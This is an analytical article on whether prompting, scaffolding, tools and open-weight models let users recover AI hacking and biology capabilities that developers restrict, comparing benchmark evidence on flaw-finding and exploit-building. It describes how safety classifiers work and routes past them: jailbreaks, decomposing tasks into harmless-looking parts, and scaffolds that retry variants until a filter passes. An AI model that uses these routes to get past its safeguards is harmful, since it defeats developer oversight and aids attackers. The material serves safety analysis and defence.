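# Whether Scaffolding and Prompting Let Users Reach Restricted AI Capabilities

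## How AI capabilities are held back and what users can add

A restricted capability is something an AI model can do, or could have learned in training, that its developer keeps from ordinary users. These capabilities are mainly in computer hacking and biology, where the same skills can be used to protect a network or break into it, or to help design a gene therapy or a dangerous virus. Users can often get more out of a model than it gives on the first request. They can word their requests better, build software that makes the model plan and retry, connect it to other programs, or trick its filters. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how much of what developers hold back these methods can recover.

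### Ability, behaviour and access

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text and code. The model's skills are in these weights, but it can refuse to use them, just as a locksmith can refuse to open a stranger's front door. Developers deliberately restrict how the model uses its skills through safeguards: they train it to refuse some requests, filter conversations, monitor use and check accounts. They also decide which customers get which version, so two people can send the same words to the same company and get very different help.

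Anthropic, which makes Claude, relies on these distinctions when it tests its models. During training it keeps a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards. In tests of version 5.1 of its two most capable models, reported in its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic measured hacking skill with the safeguards off to find out what the underlying model could do. It tested the public version to find out what ordinary customers would experience.

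Ability is the hardest of these to measure because nobody can determine it by inspecting a model's weights. Testers have to get the model to show the most it can do through prompting, surrounding software, tools or further training, which researchers call elicitation. A high score on a fair test shows that the model has the skill, but a low score may mean either that the model lacks it or that the testers elicited it poorly. A fair test therefore sets only a lower bound on a model's ability.

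### Three ways of holding a capability back

The developer can leave the capability in the model and block its use. This leaves the rest of the model unchanged, and the developer can tighten or loosen the block without retraining the model. Anthropic tightened its block in June 2026, after a reported bypass prompted a US export-control order that took its newest models offline. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had a stricter filter in place in under three weeks. The drawback is that the capability is still in the weights, so anyone who gets past the block may be able to use it.

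The developer can also make sure the model lacks the capability, by keeping the relevant material out of the training data or by training the model afterwards to lose the skill. A user who gets past every filter then has less capability to reach, perhaps none. The blogger jcmunera reports in *Claude Opus* that Anthropic deliberately reduced the offensive hacking skills of Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, compared with a stronger model it was withholding. Attackers and defenders use much the same skills, so removing them makes the model less useful to both. A developer can lift a block for vetted users, such as a hospital's security team, but cannot give them access to a skill the model lacks.

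The last way to hold back a capability is to limit which customers can use it. A general model is available to anyone, with its normal safeguards on. A restricted model is a model, or a less filtered version of one, that only approved users can use. A programme that vets users and gives them a restricted model is called trusted access.

Anthropic combines blocking with vetting in two products, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. In April 2026 it judged the first model of this class, Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for public release, and gave it only to a small group of defenders under a programme called Project Glasswing. A public version, Fable 5, followed less than three months later (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). It came out on June 9 together with Mythos 5. The current versions, both numbered 5.2, date from November 9. They cost the same and are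 the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in hacking and biology. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and organisations have to apply for it. On Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, the hacking scores in the results column for Fable are those of Mythos.

Anthropic has offered three tiers of access in its verification programme for security professionals since October 2026. According to an earlier help page, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, some uses, such as writing ransomware, were closed even to people who applied through the self-serve form. Enterprise customers outside the programme can use Mythos indirectly, through a product that scans their code for flaws (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting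 and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

Because the two products share their weights, a person who got past all of Fable's extra safeguards would in effect be using Mythos. The public Claude models in April were different and weaker, so no trick could bring out a skill that only Mythos Preview had. The release of Fable therefore gave the public a much better model, but it also put the restricted capability behind a filter instead of in a separate model. That trade may still be a good one. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that the realistic alternative to a heavily filtered Fable was using Opus, the weaker tier of Claude models, for every request, rather than an open Mythos.

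### How a request passes through the safeguards

Suppose a Fable user asks for an exploit, which is working code that uses a software flaw to break into a system. Anthropic has trained the model to decline dangerous requests, and it may refuse. Clever wording can sometimes get round this training, so Anthropic also uses safety classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous.

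The classifiers run on every request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they check everything the model reads, including stored memory, attached files and web search results. Anthropic has described a two-stage check for hacking requests in version 5.1. A probe, which is a simple detector that works on the intermediate numbers the model computes while it processes text, screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to hacking. A trained language model then examines those conversations, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block them. The more expensive check therefore runs on only part of the traffic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* says the filtering system that Anthropic introduced in 2026 catches bad prompts more reliably and at a much lower cost.

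A block can come before the model has written anything or partway through an answer. If it comes partway through, *Refusals and fallback*, an Anthropic guide for programmers, says to discard the partial answer.

When a request is blocked, the system usually runs it again on a weaker model, Opus 4.8 for hacking or Opus 5 for biology. This is called fallback. In Anthropic's own apps it happens automatically, with a notice to the user and a label on the answer, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Developers who use the API have to turn fallback on themselves. Otherwise they get an empty or incomplete answer marked as a refusal, usually with the policy area that triggered it. Only a classifier's block triggers fallback, so if Fable itself writes a refusal, the request is not rerun on Opus. Opus has safeguards too and may also block the request, in which case the user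 can reword it or apply for verified access.

Anthropic also keeps Fable conversations for 30 days by default for safety monitoring and analyses patterns of misuse after the fact. It charges for certain blocked requests, including those in biology, to discourage people from probing the filters on a large scale. Blocked hacking requests are free if the block comes before any output, because Anthropic bills only in categories where it measures few false alarms, and hacking is not yet one of them.

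False alarms are partly deliberate. Anthropic sets the classifiers to catch many requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that harmful ones are less likely to get through. It calls this band of merely suspicious requests a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In Fable 5's first days, the Understanding AI writer asked it "What is protein?" and was switched to Opus. Anthropic had also planned to secretly lower the quality of answers about building rival AI models, but gave up the secrecy within about a day of the protests.

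Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. In early testing, Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks with version 5.2 than with 5.1, including drops of about 60% in hacking and 40% in biology, and it maintains that the safeguards are as robust as before. Anthropic has an interest in making both claims, since customers dislike being blocked and regulators object to gaps in the safeguards.

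The restrictions have also changed. Since version 5.1, anyone may use Fable to look for flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program. The classifiers still block the same search in compiled programs, because people without the source code are more often attackers. They also block users from building exploits, which is ordinary work for security staff but which Anthropic considers too risky to open to everyone.

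The system seems to work as intended when users simply ask for help. The classifiers fired so consistently across Anthropic's hacking tests that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, and Anthropic concluded that the public model gives no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 did. That conclusion depends on the classifiers firing, and a user who gets around them is no longer limited to Opus 4.8's level of help.

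### What a user can add

The easiest thing for users to add is a better prompt. A clear goal, relevant background and a worked example can turn a vague answer into a usable one, and developers don't object to users providing them.

A scaffold, also called a harness, goes further. It is software that uses a language model's answers to carry out a task, whereas a model on its own answers once and stops. The scaffold prompts the model for a plan and carries out the first step, for example by running a program or opening a file. It then feeds the result back, has the model check whether the step succeeded, and tries again if it did not. Coding assistants work this way, and some run for days.

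Even a very small piece of scaffolding can have a measurable effect. ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and awards up to 16 points for progress towards a working exploit. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 on it with the safeguards off, so the test didn't involve bypassing them. In one condition, the model made a single uninterrupted attempt of up to 300 turns. In the other, the software told it to keep trying whenever it gave up early without full success. The average rose from 11.80 points to 12.61, or about 7%. This modest gain measures the value of added persistence, not of a whole scaffold, because the original setup already let the model take hundreds of steps. Sometimes a stronger model makes the scaffold unnecessary. Anthropic says earlier Claude models needed an elaborate harness to play Pokémon, while Fable 5 finished one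 of the games from screenshots alone.

Tools and search can supply knowledge and skills that a model lacks. A model that never learned a fact can look it up, and one that is poor at analysing compiled programs can run specialised software. A second model can check the first one's work or take over the part it refuses. Open-weight models are well suited to taking over refused work because anyone can download their parameters, run them privately and fine-tune them, without a developer's classifier between the user and the model.

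All of these have ordinary uses, but jailbreaks have few or none outside security research. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards, and Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak reaches only into the safety margin, where requests are probably harmless anyway. A narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely immune to jailbreaks. A related method, decomposition, requires no forbidden request. The user splits the restricted task into parts that each look harmless, then combines the answers.

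A scaffold that plans and retries can make a weak model more capable, but it can also get a stronger model past its filter by submitting variations of a request until one passes. Anthropic therefore includes custom harnesses and pipelines of several models among the attacks it tests for. When someone reports reaching a restricted capability with a scaffold, the remedy depends on which of these the scaffold did. A better filter might be enough if the scaffold got the stronger model past its filter, but a stricter filter on that model would change nothing if the scaffold made a weaker model perform better.

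Which route makes sense depends on where the capability is. The table lists what could work in principle.

| How the developer holds the capability back | Where the capability is | Routes that could in principle reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks it in a model that has it | In the weights, behind safeguards | A jailbreak; decomposition; a scaffold that keeps retrying |
| Removes it or never trains it in | Absent from the weights, or present only in traces | Search and tools that supply the missing knowledge; further training, if the model is open-weight |
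| Gives a stronger model only to approved users | In a model that the user cannot query | A scaffold around a general model; a rival or open-weight model of similar strength; misuse of an approved account |

The first and last rows both apply to Fable and Mythos. A user without approval can try to get past Fable's safeguards, or try to build an equally capable system from weaker components instead.

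People disagree about how much restricted capability users can reach in these ways. Some think restrictions hold back little, because a general model with good prompts, a scaffold and ordinary tools already does most of what the restricted model does. Others think restricted models have abilities, above all in building working exploits, that scaffolding cannot draw out of a weaker model. A third group thinks restrictions make misuse require skill, money, time and a risk of discovery, which will deter most people but not the most determined.

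## The case that restrictions hold back little

People who think restrictions hold back little argue that capability comes more from the workflow around a model than from the model itself. In *Mythos*, an article for the security training company SANS, O'Connor and Roccia argue that what people admire in Mythos was "already possible with a good harness and maybe a few more iterations". They concede that Mythos makes the work easier. Neither has used it, though both have used Fable. If they are right, withholding Mythos mainly makes the work less convenient, because anyone willing to do the engineering can get most of the same results without it.

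Stanislav Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, makes the same argument in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, writing that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". He divides the work into scanning a large codebase for places worth reading, spotting flaws there, checking that they are real, writing fixes and, for an attacker, building exploits. Fort thinks these steps need very different amounts of intelligence. Wide coverage can make up for weaker reasoning, because a cheap model can be run on all the code, while users of an expensive one have to guess where to run it.

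Anthropic's account of its method gives this argument some support, because the method can be used with any capable model. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a simple scaffold. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container, started Anthropic's ordinary coding agent with Mythos Preview inside it, and gave it a one-paragraph instruction to find a security flaw. The model first rated each of the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a flaw. Separate copies then worked down the list, and a final copy checked their reports. About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw, along with several dozen other findings.

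### What the replications tested

Anthropic had published details of a few flaws that already had patches, so outsiders could try other models on the same code. AISLE and another company, Vidoc Security, did so within weeks. Both sell security products built around other companies' models, so they stand to gain if buyers decide that the surrounding system matters more than the model. *CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026), from the National University of Singapore, reports a third test and presents a flaw-finding agent of the same name. The researchers have no product to sell, but they were promoting their own method.

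| Test | What the model was told | Was the flaw already public? | Runs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE (Fort) | The flawed function and some background; often a hint about what to consider | Yes, and patched | One per model at first; three for most models in a FreeBSD retest | Not counted at first; later measured on the patched FreeBSD function |
| Vidoc Security | Which file to examine | Yes, and patched | Three per model and flaw | Not counted |
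| Code-Augur (Luo and colleagues) | Not stated for this test; the agent normally starts from a whole codebase | Yes | Not stated | The agent reports a flaw only if it can produce an input that triggers it |

AISLE tested eight small or open models, giving each a single request and no tools. All eight detected the flaw in FreeBSD, another free operating system, where the code copies more data into a fixed space than it can hold. The smallest model uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens (word fragments). The OpenBSD flaw, which depends on how the computer handles very large numbers, was much harder. GPT-OSS-120b recovered it fully and another model recovered it partly. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, classed the OpenBSD code as robust. Fort calls this unevenness a jagged frontier, and says his results are an upper bound on what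 the models would achieve in an unaided search.

After publication, a reader, Chase Brower, gave one of the small models the patched FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times each on both the unpatched and patched versions. Every run found the flaw in the unpatched code. On the patched code, 12 of the 18 runs reported a flaw that was no longer there, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time.

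Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a more realistic test. Its researchers ran two public models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in the open-source coding agent opencode. They told the model which file to examine but not where in the file the flaw was. The model divided the file into pieces, and a separate agent examined each piece and could read other files to check a suspected flaw. Both models found the flaws in FreeBSD and the cryptography library Botan in all three runs. Opus also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 never found it. Neither model reproduced the flaws in the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL. The closest wolfSSL run reached the right lines and identified a missing check, but misstated its purpose. Across all five cases, 15 of 30 runs were exact matches, at a cost of under $30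 per file.

Code-Augur, by contrast, makes its model write a test inside the program whenever it judges a piece of code safe. The test states the assumption behind that judgement. A fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs, then tries to break the assumption. If it succeeds, the agent has found either a real flaw or a mistake in its analysis. Using DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, Code-Augur took 2.25 hours and $1.39 to find a wolfSSL flaw that Mythos had reported first. Luo and colleagues describe this experiment in one sentence, so $1.39 may be the cost of one lucky run. A similar caveat applies to Anthropic's figures. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which of the thousand runs it would be.

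The larger comparison in the same paper is better evidence for the workflow view. The team ran Code-Augur and Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, with the same two models on two collections of real software. The totals below include both the known flaws that each combination reproduced and the new ones it found.

| Flaws found across both collections | DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
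|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 55 | 80 |
| Code-Augur | 100 | 117 |

DeepSeek, an open-weight model, found more flaws in the Code-Augur scaffold than Sonnet 4.6 found in the plainer Claude Code, and its audits cost $2.19 on average, against $16.04 for Sonnet's. But the whole advantage came from previously unknown flaws. Of the 63 known ones, every combination of model and scaffold found between 37 and 42. Sonnet 4.6 is also far less capable than Mythos, so the result shows that a good scaffold can make up for some gap in model capability, but not how large a gap.

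### Recognising a flaw and finding one

AISLE's first test skipped the hardest part of the search. Becker and Martin (2026), in *You Don't Need Mythos. You Need a System*, call recognising a flaw in a chosen function the easiest step. Their objection is notable because they share Fort's conclusion about systems and models and work for Theori, which sells a competing scanner.

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which contains a serious flaw. A model reads them all and always recognises the real flaw, but wrongly flags 5% of the sound functions. That gives 9,999 × 0.05, or about 500 false alarms. The user has about 501 reports to check, each with about a 0.2% chance of being correct. The model would still get a perfect score on a test that showed it only the flawed function.

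The 5% is an assumption. AISLE's figure of 12 wrong answers in 18 runs would be far too high to use instead, because a freshly repaired function looks much more suspicious than ordinary code. But asking again might not clear the false alarms. In AISLE's retest, three of the six models were wrong about the repaired code in all three runs, so a majority vote among each model's answers would not have corrected those mistakes.

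Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much the narrowing helps. Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning tools, asked five models to find the flaw using a plain prompt, and ran each task eight times per model. Given the whole file, no model fully and correctly explained either the FreeBSD or the OpenBSD flaw in any run. When given only the relevant function, all three commercial models identified the FreeBSD flaw in every run, although none gave the complete mechanism. The OpenBSD flaw remained difficult, and Opus 4.6 got it entirely right once and mostly right seven times, while Gemini 3.1 Pro missed it in all eight runs.

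### Whether a scaffold can narrow and check

The replicators reply that nobody has to show the model the right function by hand, because software can do it. Their data support this for one model, within a single file. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs but found it in all three of Vidoc Security's, where the model itself had split the file into pieces. The two companies used different prompts and scoring rules, but scoring alone does not easily explain a gap this wide. Splitting the file this way did not help GPT-5.4.

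Vidoc did not publish how many false alarms its test produced. The model split the FreeBSD file into 42 pieces, one of which contained the flaw. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the other 41 would produce about two false reports, which is manageable for one file but much less so for thousands.

AISLE went further in a second experiment. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a deliberately crude scanner that sends every file in a codebase to a cheap model, GPT-5.4-nano. The model writes a short briefing on the file, looks for flaws, and then reviews each finding over several rounds in which it can search the rest of the code. The scanner doesn't run programs or make plans. Fort ran it for ten hours on about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. All the work in the article, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost under $100.

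Before the full scan, Fort tested six models on the file containing Anthropic's FreeBSD flaw, running each three times on the old version and three times on the repaired one. This time 17 of the 18 runs on the repaired file were correct, and GPT-OSS-20b, which had raised a false alarm every time in the earlier test, raised none. The checking stage therefore seems to work, though it also seems to cause some missed flaws. Only 13 of the 18 runs on the old file found the flaw, and Qwen3 32B found it in only one of three runs, down from all three in the earlier test. Part of that drop may come from the longer text, since the models had to read 1,653 lines instead of one function.

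The kernel scan is harder to judge. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review, many of them wrong. Fort sorted them by the system's confidence and examined the top 30 or 40 with the help of coding assistants. Some were real, including one that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. The security team was still investigating another, a memory error about 26 years old. Fort doesn't say how many of the 30 or 40 were false, or how many real flaws were further down the list. He also doesn't show that Anthropic's flaw would have ranked near the top if the scan had covered the old code. He doesn't claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw again, and he expects that this method would miss many of AISLE's more complex discoveries.

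Cheap models can therefore find some unknown flaws in a huge codebase without anyone pointing them to the right function, and a person can review enough of the output to make the effort worthwhile. This is much more than the first test showed, but it still falls far short of showing that cheap models find what Mythos finds.

Becker and Martin report matching more of Anthropic's results, but in less detail. They ran Theori's product, using Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on four of the codebases that Anthropic had discussed. They report finding the FreeBSD, OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws, probably a fourth in the virtual-machine software Firecracker, and twelve more that Anthropic had not published. Nobody chose which functions the system should examine, but Theori did choose the subsystems, knowing that each contained a flaw. For OpenBSD, that left about 29,000 lines to search. The paper does not give the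 number of runs or the false-alarm rate. Its severity counts are also inconsistent, with eleven of the twelve extra findings rated high in the summary but only nine in the results table.

Some suspected flaws can be checked without AI judgement. If the flaw involves a program misusing its memory, the user can run the program with a detector that catches the error as it happens. Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 Firefox bugs they found this way with Opus 4.6 were real. The detector is a public tool, so restricting Mythos doesn't stop anyone from using it. However, it can't confirm every kind of flaw. A program that trusts a forged certificate, as Botan did, may run normally, and Luo and colleagues had to check flaws of that kind by reading the code themselves.

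### What later results add

Fort's June follow-up, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, counted CVEs, the public identifiers for confirmed flaws. AISLE and Anthropic each had three in FreeBSD. In one release of the encryption software OpenSSL, AISLE had five, and Anthropic shared the credit for one of them. These flaws were new when AISLE found them, so a model could not have been recalling a published answer, and the projects' maintainers had confirmed them. But the count depends on where and how hard each company looked. By November 2, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, a scale that none of the replications approached.

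The sceptics' favourite example is curl, a data-transfer program. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received a Mythos report in May and described the outcome in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). According to Fort, the report listed five flaws as confirmed, but curl's team accepted only one, of low severity. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos did better than earlier tools. But people and other AI systems had already reviewed curl extensively, so there may have been little left to find. By contrast, wolfSSL's developers say Mythos found real problems in their software that every other layer of their testing had missed.

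Mythos's own false-alarm rate would help settle the comparison, but outsiders know only part of it. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that outside firms reviewed 1,900 of 23,019 candidate bugs and judged 90.8% of those reviewed to be real. Bruce Schneier and David Lie had complained in April's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that nobody outside Anthropic could see the rate before filtering. The review doesn't establish that rate, because Anthropic's practice was to send the most severe findings to human reviewers first.

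Another Semgrep test, *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026), measured how well models find a common web flaw that lets one user open another user's records. Mythos found 20 of 144 real cases, or 13.9%, while the public model Claude Opus 5 found 38.2%. This ranking is weak evidence about the model, because Mythos was available only inside Anthropic's own scanning product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and Semgrep scored it by a different method from the rest. The same article reports that GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many cases in its best harness as in its worst, and concludes that the harness matters more than the model. But the models Semgrep ran without a special harness differed from one another by a factor of 5.7, so on these figures the two matter about equally.

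These results are fair evidence that other models could also find flaws in source code, as Mythos did. Anthropic's decision to let Fable users search source code is consistent with that. The replications did not test the work that Fable's classifiers still block, on compiled programs and exploits. Vidoc did not attempt the FreeBSD exploit. AISLE only asked its models to reason about one, and none of them came up with the inventive step that Mythos's version depended on. Fort expects the gap to narrow once such models have tools and room to experiment, and O'Connor and Roccia think a bit more engineering would close it. Neither article includes an experiment that tests this, and in June Fort wrote that AISLE did not claim to match Mythos at writing exploits.

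## The case that restricted models do what scaffolding cannot supply

People who defend restricted models can accept most of what AISLE and Vidoc Security found. Anthropic also thinks general models are good at finding flaws. In April, Carlini and colleagues advised defenders without access to Mythos Preview to start with models like Opus 4.6, and expected this to turn up hundreds of flaws. According to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic worried most that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then join them into a complete one. On this view, finding flaws was already easy, but building working exploits was still hard, and a weaker model could not do it by planning better or trying again.

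### From a crash to control of a program

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) breaks exploit-building into five stages. First, the attacker's input has to reach the faulty code. Second, it has to trigger the flaw, which often shows up as a crash. Third, the attacker turns the crash into a reliable way to read or change some of the program's data. Chrome's V8 engine keeps that data in a walled-off area of memory called a sandbox, so the fourth stage is to get outside it. The fifth stage is full code execution, in which the attacker makes the program run instructions of their choosing. In a browser, this is like taking control of an entire tab.

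The later stages of an attack are harder than causing a crash because the attacker has to make the program fail in one particular way, repeatedly, while it keeps running. Modern software also shuffles the location of its code and data, so the attacker has to work out the layout during the attack. A late error can waste all the earlier work. When Mythos Preview succeeded, it usually had some control inside the sandbox within about 40 turns (a turn is one round of thinking plus one tool call), but it needed between 110 and 200 to finish.

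### The same scaffold for every model

Of the two main tests, ExploitBench better separates the model's effect from the scaffold's, because every model ran in the same simple software. Lee and Brumley gave nine models the benchmark's 41 V8 flaws, together with the patch for each, so the models did not have to find the flaws themselves. V8's normal defences were on. Each model had three runs per flaw, and a program checked the results without an AI judge. The table counts the flaws on which at least one of the three runs reached each stage.

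| Model | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Got outside the sandbox | Full code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold | 31 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 (open-weight) | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

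In a second round, the software also prompted models that got stuck or stopped early. Across both rounds, Mythos Preview reached full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. By late May, the public leaderboard showed two for GPT-5.5 and none for any other model. Cheng and colleagues point out that GPT-5.5 reached those two only in a proprietary scaffold.

The scaffolds mostly changed results at the intermediate levels. With added prompting, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13. Codex raised the count from 13 to 20 and cut the average cost of a run from $51 to $10. The same prompting lowered Gemini's count from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. Neither the prompting nor Codex increased the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 got outside the sandbox.

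Anthropic ran the trials of its own models, including Mythos Preview, and passed the transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified the results. The flaws were public, so a model could have remembered a published exploit. The grader made simple copying harder by changing the memory layout between rounds, which defeated 429 submissions that relied on fixed addresses. In one case, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Lee had privately discussed with the person who wrote an earlier exploit for the same flaw. The two had dismissed the plan as too complicated.

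A bigger worry is that the models may not have competed on equal terms. The eight public models ran through their makers' ordinary interfaces, where safeguards may have held some of them back. Anthropic warns that, for this reason, its later scores, obtained with all safeguards off, may not be comparable with leaderboard entries. Safeguards could explain some of the gap but are unlikely to explain all of it, since GPT-5.5 worked on most of the flaws and got partway up the ladder on many of them.

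### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covered a much wider range of software, with 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the core of the Linux operating system. Academics designed the benchmark with help from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For each flaw, the model received the source code, a description and an input that triggered the problem, and had two hours to build an exploit. Trusted-access programmes let the researchers turn off the companies' filters. The researchers also turned off the standard defences of the software under attack.

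For an attempt to succeed, the exploit had to retrieve a secret that only unauthorised code could read, and an AI judge had to agree that the model had used the assigned flaw and not an easier one. The last column of the table shows the results after the researchers turned the defences on and retested each model on the tasks it had solved.

| Model and scaffold | Successes | Secrets retrieved by any route | Successes with defences on |
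|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Claude Code | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1, Claude Code | 4 | 11 | 0 |

Most of the models ran in their own maker's scaffold, so comparing Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 also means comparing Claude Code with Codex. But four of the seven models ran in Claude Code, and they scored 157, 15, 7 and 4. A difference between scaffolds can't explain that spread, or why GPT-5.5 more than doubled GPT-5.4's score when both ran in Codex.

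There are smaller reasons to distrust the exact figures. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 trials. Cheng and colleagues describe the prompts as identical for all models, but the paper says Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. A single Claude model judged those trials. When the researchers checked it against experts on 58 runs, it made two mistakes, both times crediting an exploit that used the wrong flaw. Mythos Preview's 157 may therefore be a little high. Other models' scores may be low, since GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks, and Opus 4.7, whose offensive skills Anthropic had reportedly reduced on purpose, often gave up early after deciding that the flaw was not exploitable. None of this comes close to explaining the tenfold difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6.

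The scores also look low partly because many of the flaws do not permit full code execution. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the benchmark's creators told the research group that perhaps 60–70% do. If 65% do, Mythos Preview solved about 27% of the solvable tasks.

GPT-5.5 is the difficult case for this view. It was publicly available within weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement, and if any route to the secret counts, it had nearly as many successes, 210 to Mythos Preview's 226. It also solved more of the Linux tasks, 22 to 12. But it was far behind on ExploitBench, and the defences probably explain much of that gap. On ExploitGym's V8 tasks, Mythos Preview had 38 successes and GPT-5.5 had 27 with the defences off, but with them on the counts fell to 17 and 3, which is much closer to the ExploitBench result. On the Linux tasks, GPT-5.5 still led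 8 to 3 with the defences on. Mythos Preview therefore had a large advantage against a hardened browser engine, but no general advantage of that size over the best public model.

That public model still had its filters off. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on and used ordinary prompts, in 88.2% of cases the filters blocked GPT-5.5 before it used any tool, and in the rest it made no progress towards an exploit. An ordinary customer using such prompts would have got far fewer than 120 exploits.

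### Easier targets and the Firefox result

The gap is smaller on easier work. Cheng and colleagues tested Claude models in a simulation on 12 smart contracts, small programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview exploited all of them and took $35 million in simulated funds, while the next-best model took about $20 million. Bugcrowd, a security company where Brumley also works, thinks public models can probably already exploit easier targets than V8.

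The Firefox comparison seems to show a far larger gap. Opus 4.6 had turned the flaws it found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits. The test left out the browser's sandbox and other outer defences, so these exploits would not have taken over a normal copy of Firefox without further work.

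In addition, almost all of the 181 exploits, which came from 250 trials, used the same two flaws, according to the blogger harshitrathod's (2026) summary of Anthropic's system card for the model. Without those two flaws, Mythos Preview's rate of full success falls to 4.4% and Opus 4.6's to about zero, according to *Firefox 147*, another summary of the card. Opus 4.6 nearly always failed even with the same two flaws available, so the difference in skill is real, but the gap between 181 and 2 mostly measures how reliably each model could exploit two unusually easy flaws.

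Epoch AI's estimate is a better guide to the size of the jump. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. It also concluded that the advance in finding flaws was much less certain, because Anthropic's partners had sharply increased their spending on the search at the same time.

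### Whether more attempts would have closed the gap

Lee and Brumley argue that the weaker models lacked the necessary reasoning and that more turns would not have helped. They say each stage takes roughly ten times as many turns as the one before, but this reason is weak because, by their own averages, Mythos Preview took 63 turns to reach the faulty code and 206 to get outside the sandbox. Their better reason is that failed runs ended with widely varying numbers of turns left. If the models had been short of turns, those runs would have clustered at the limit.

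Some of those models may have stopped too soon, which a scaffold can correct. The second round of ExploitBench tested this by prompting them to continue. Opus 4.7 then escaped the sandbox on one flaw instead of none, but still never reached full code execution. ExploitGym found a similar pattern when it extended the time limit to six hours per task. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes in the first half hour and added almost none after that, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after the second hour.

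These experiments gave the weaker models longer attempts but not many more of them, which matters because the cost per run differed so much. On ExploitBench, a run with Mythos Preview cost about $204 on average, and three such runs cost about as much as 60 runs of GPT-5.5 in Codex.

Suppose GPT-5.5 had a 1% chance of exploiting each flaw in a single run. Three runs per flaw would produce about one success across all 41 flaws, which is what the paper reports for Codex. With 60 runs per flaw, the chance of at least one success on a given flaw would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%, so GPT-5.5 would be expected to exploit 18 or 19 of the flaws, as many as Mythos Preview did in the first round. If instead GPT-5.5 could exploit only one of the flaws, the extra runs would not increase that number.

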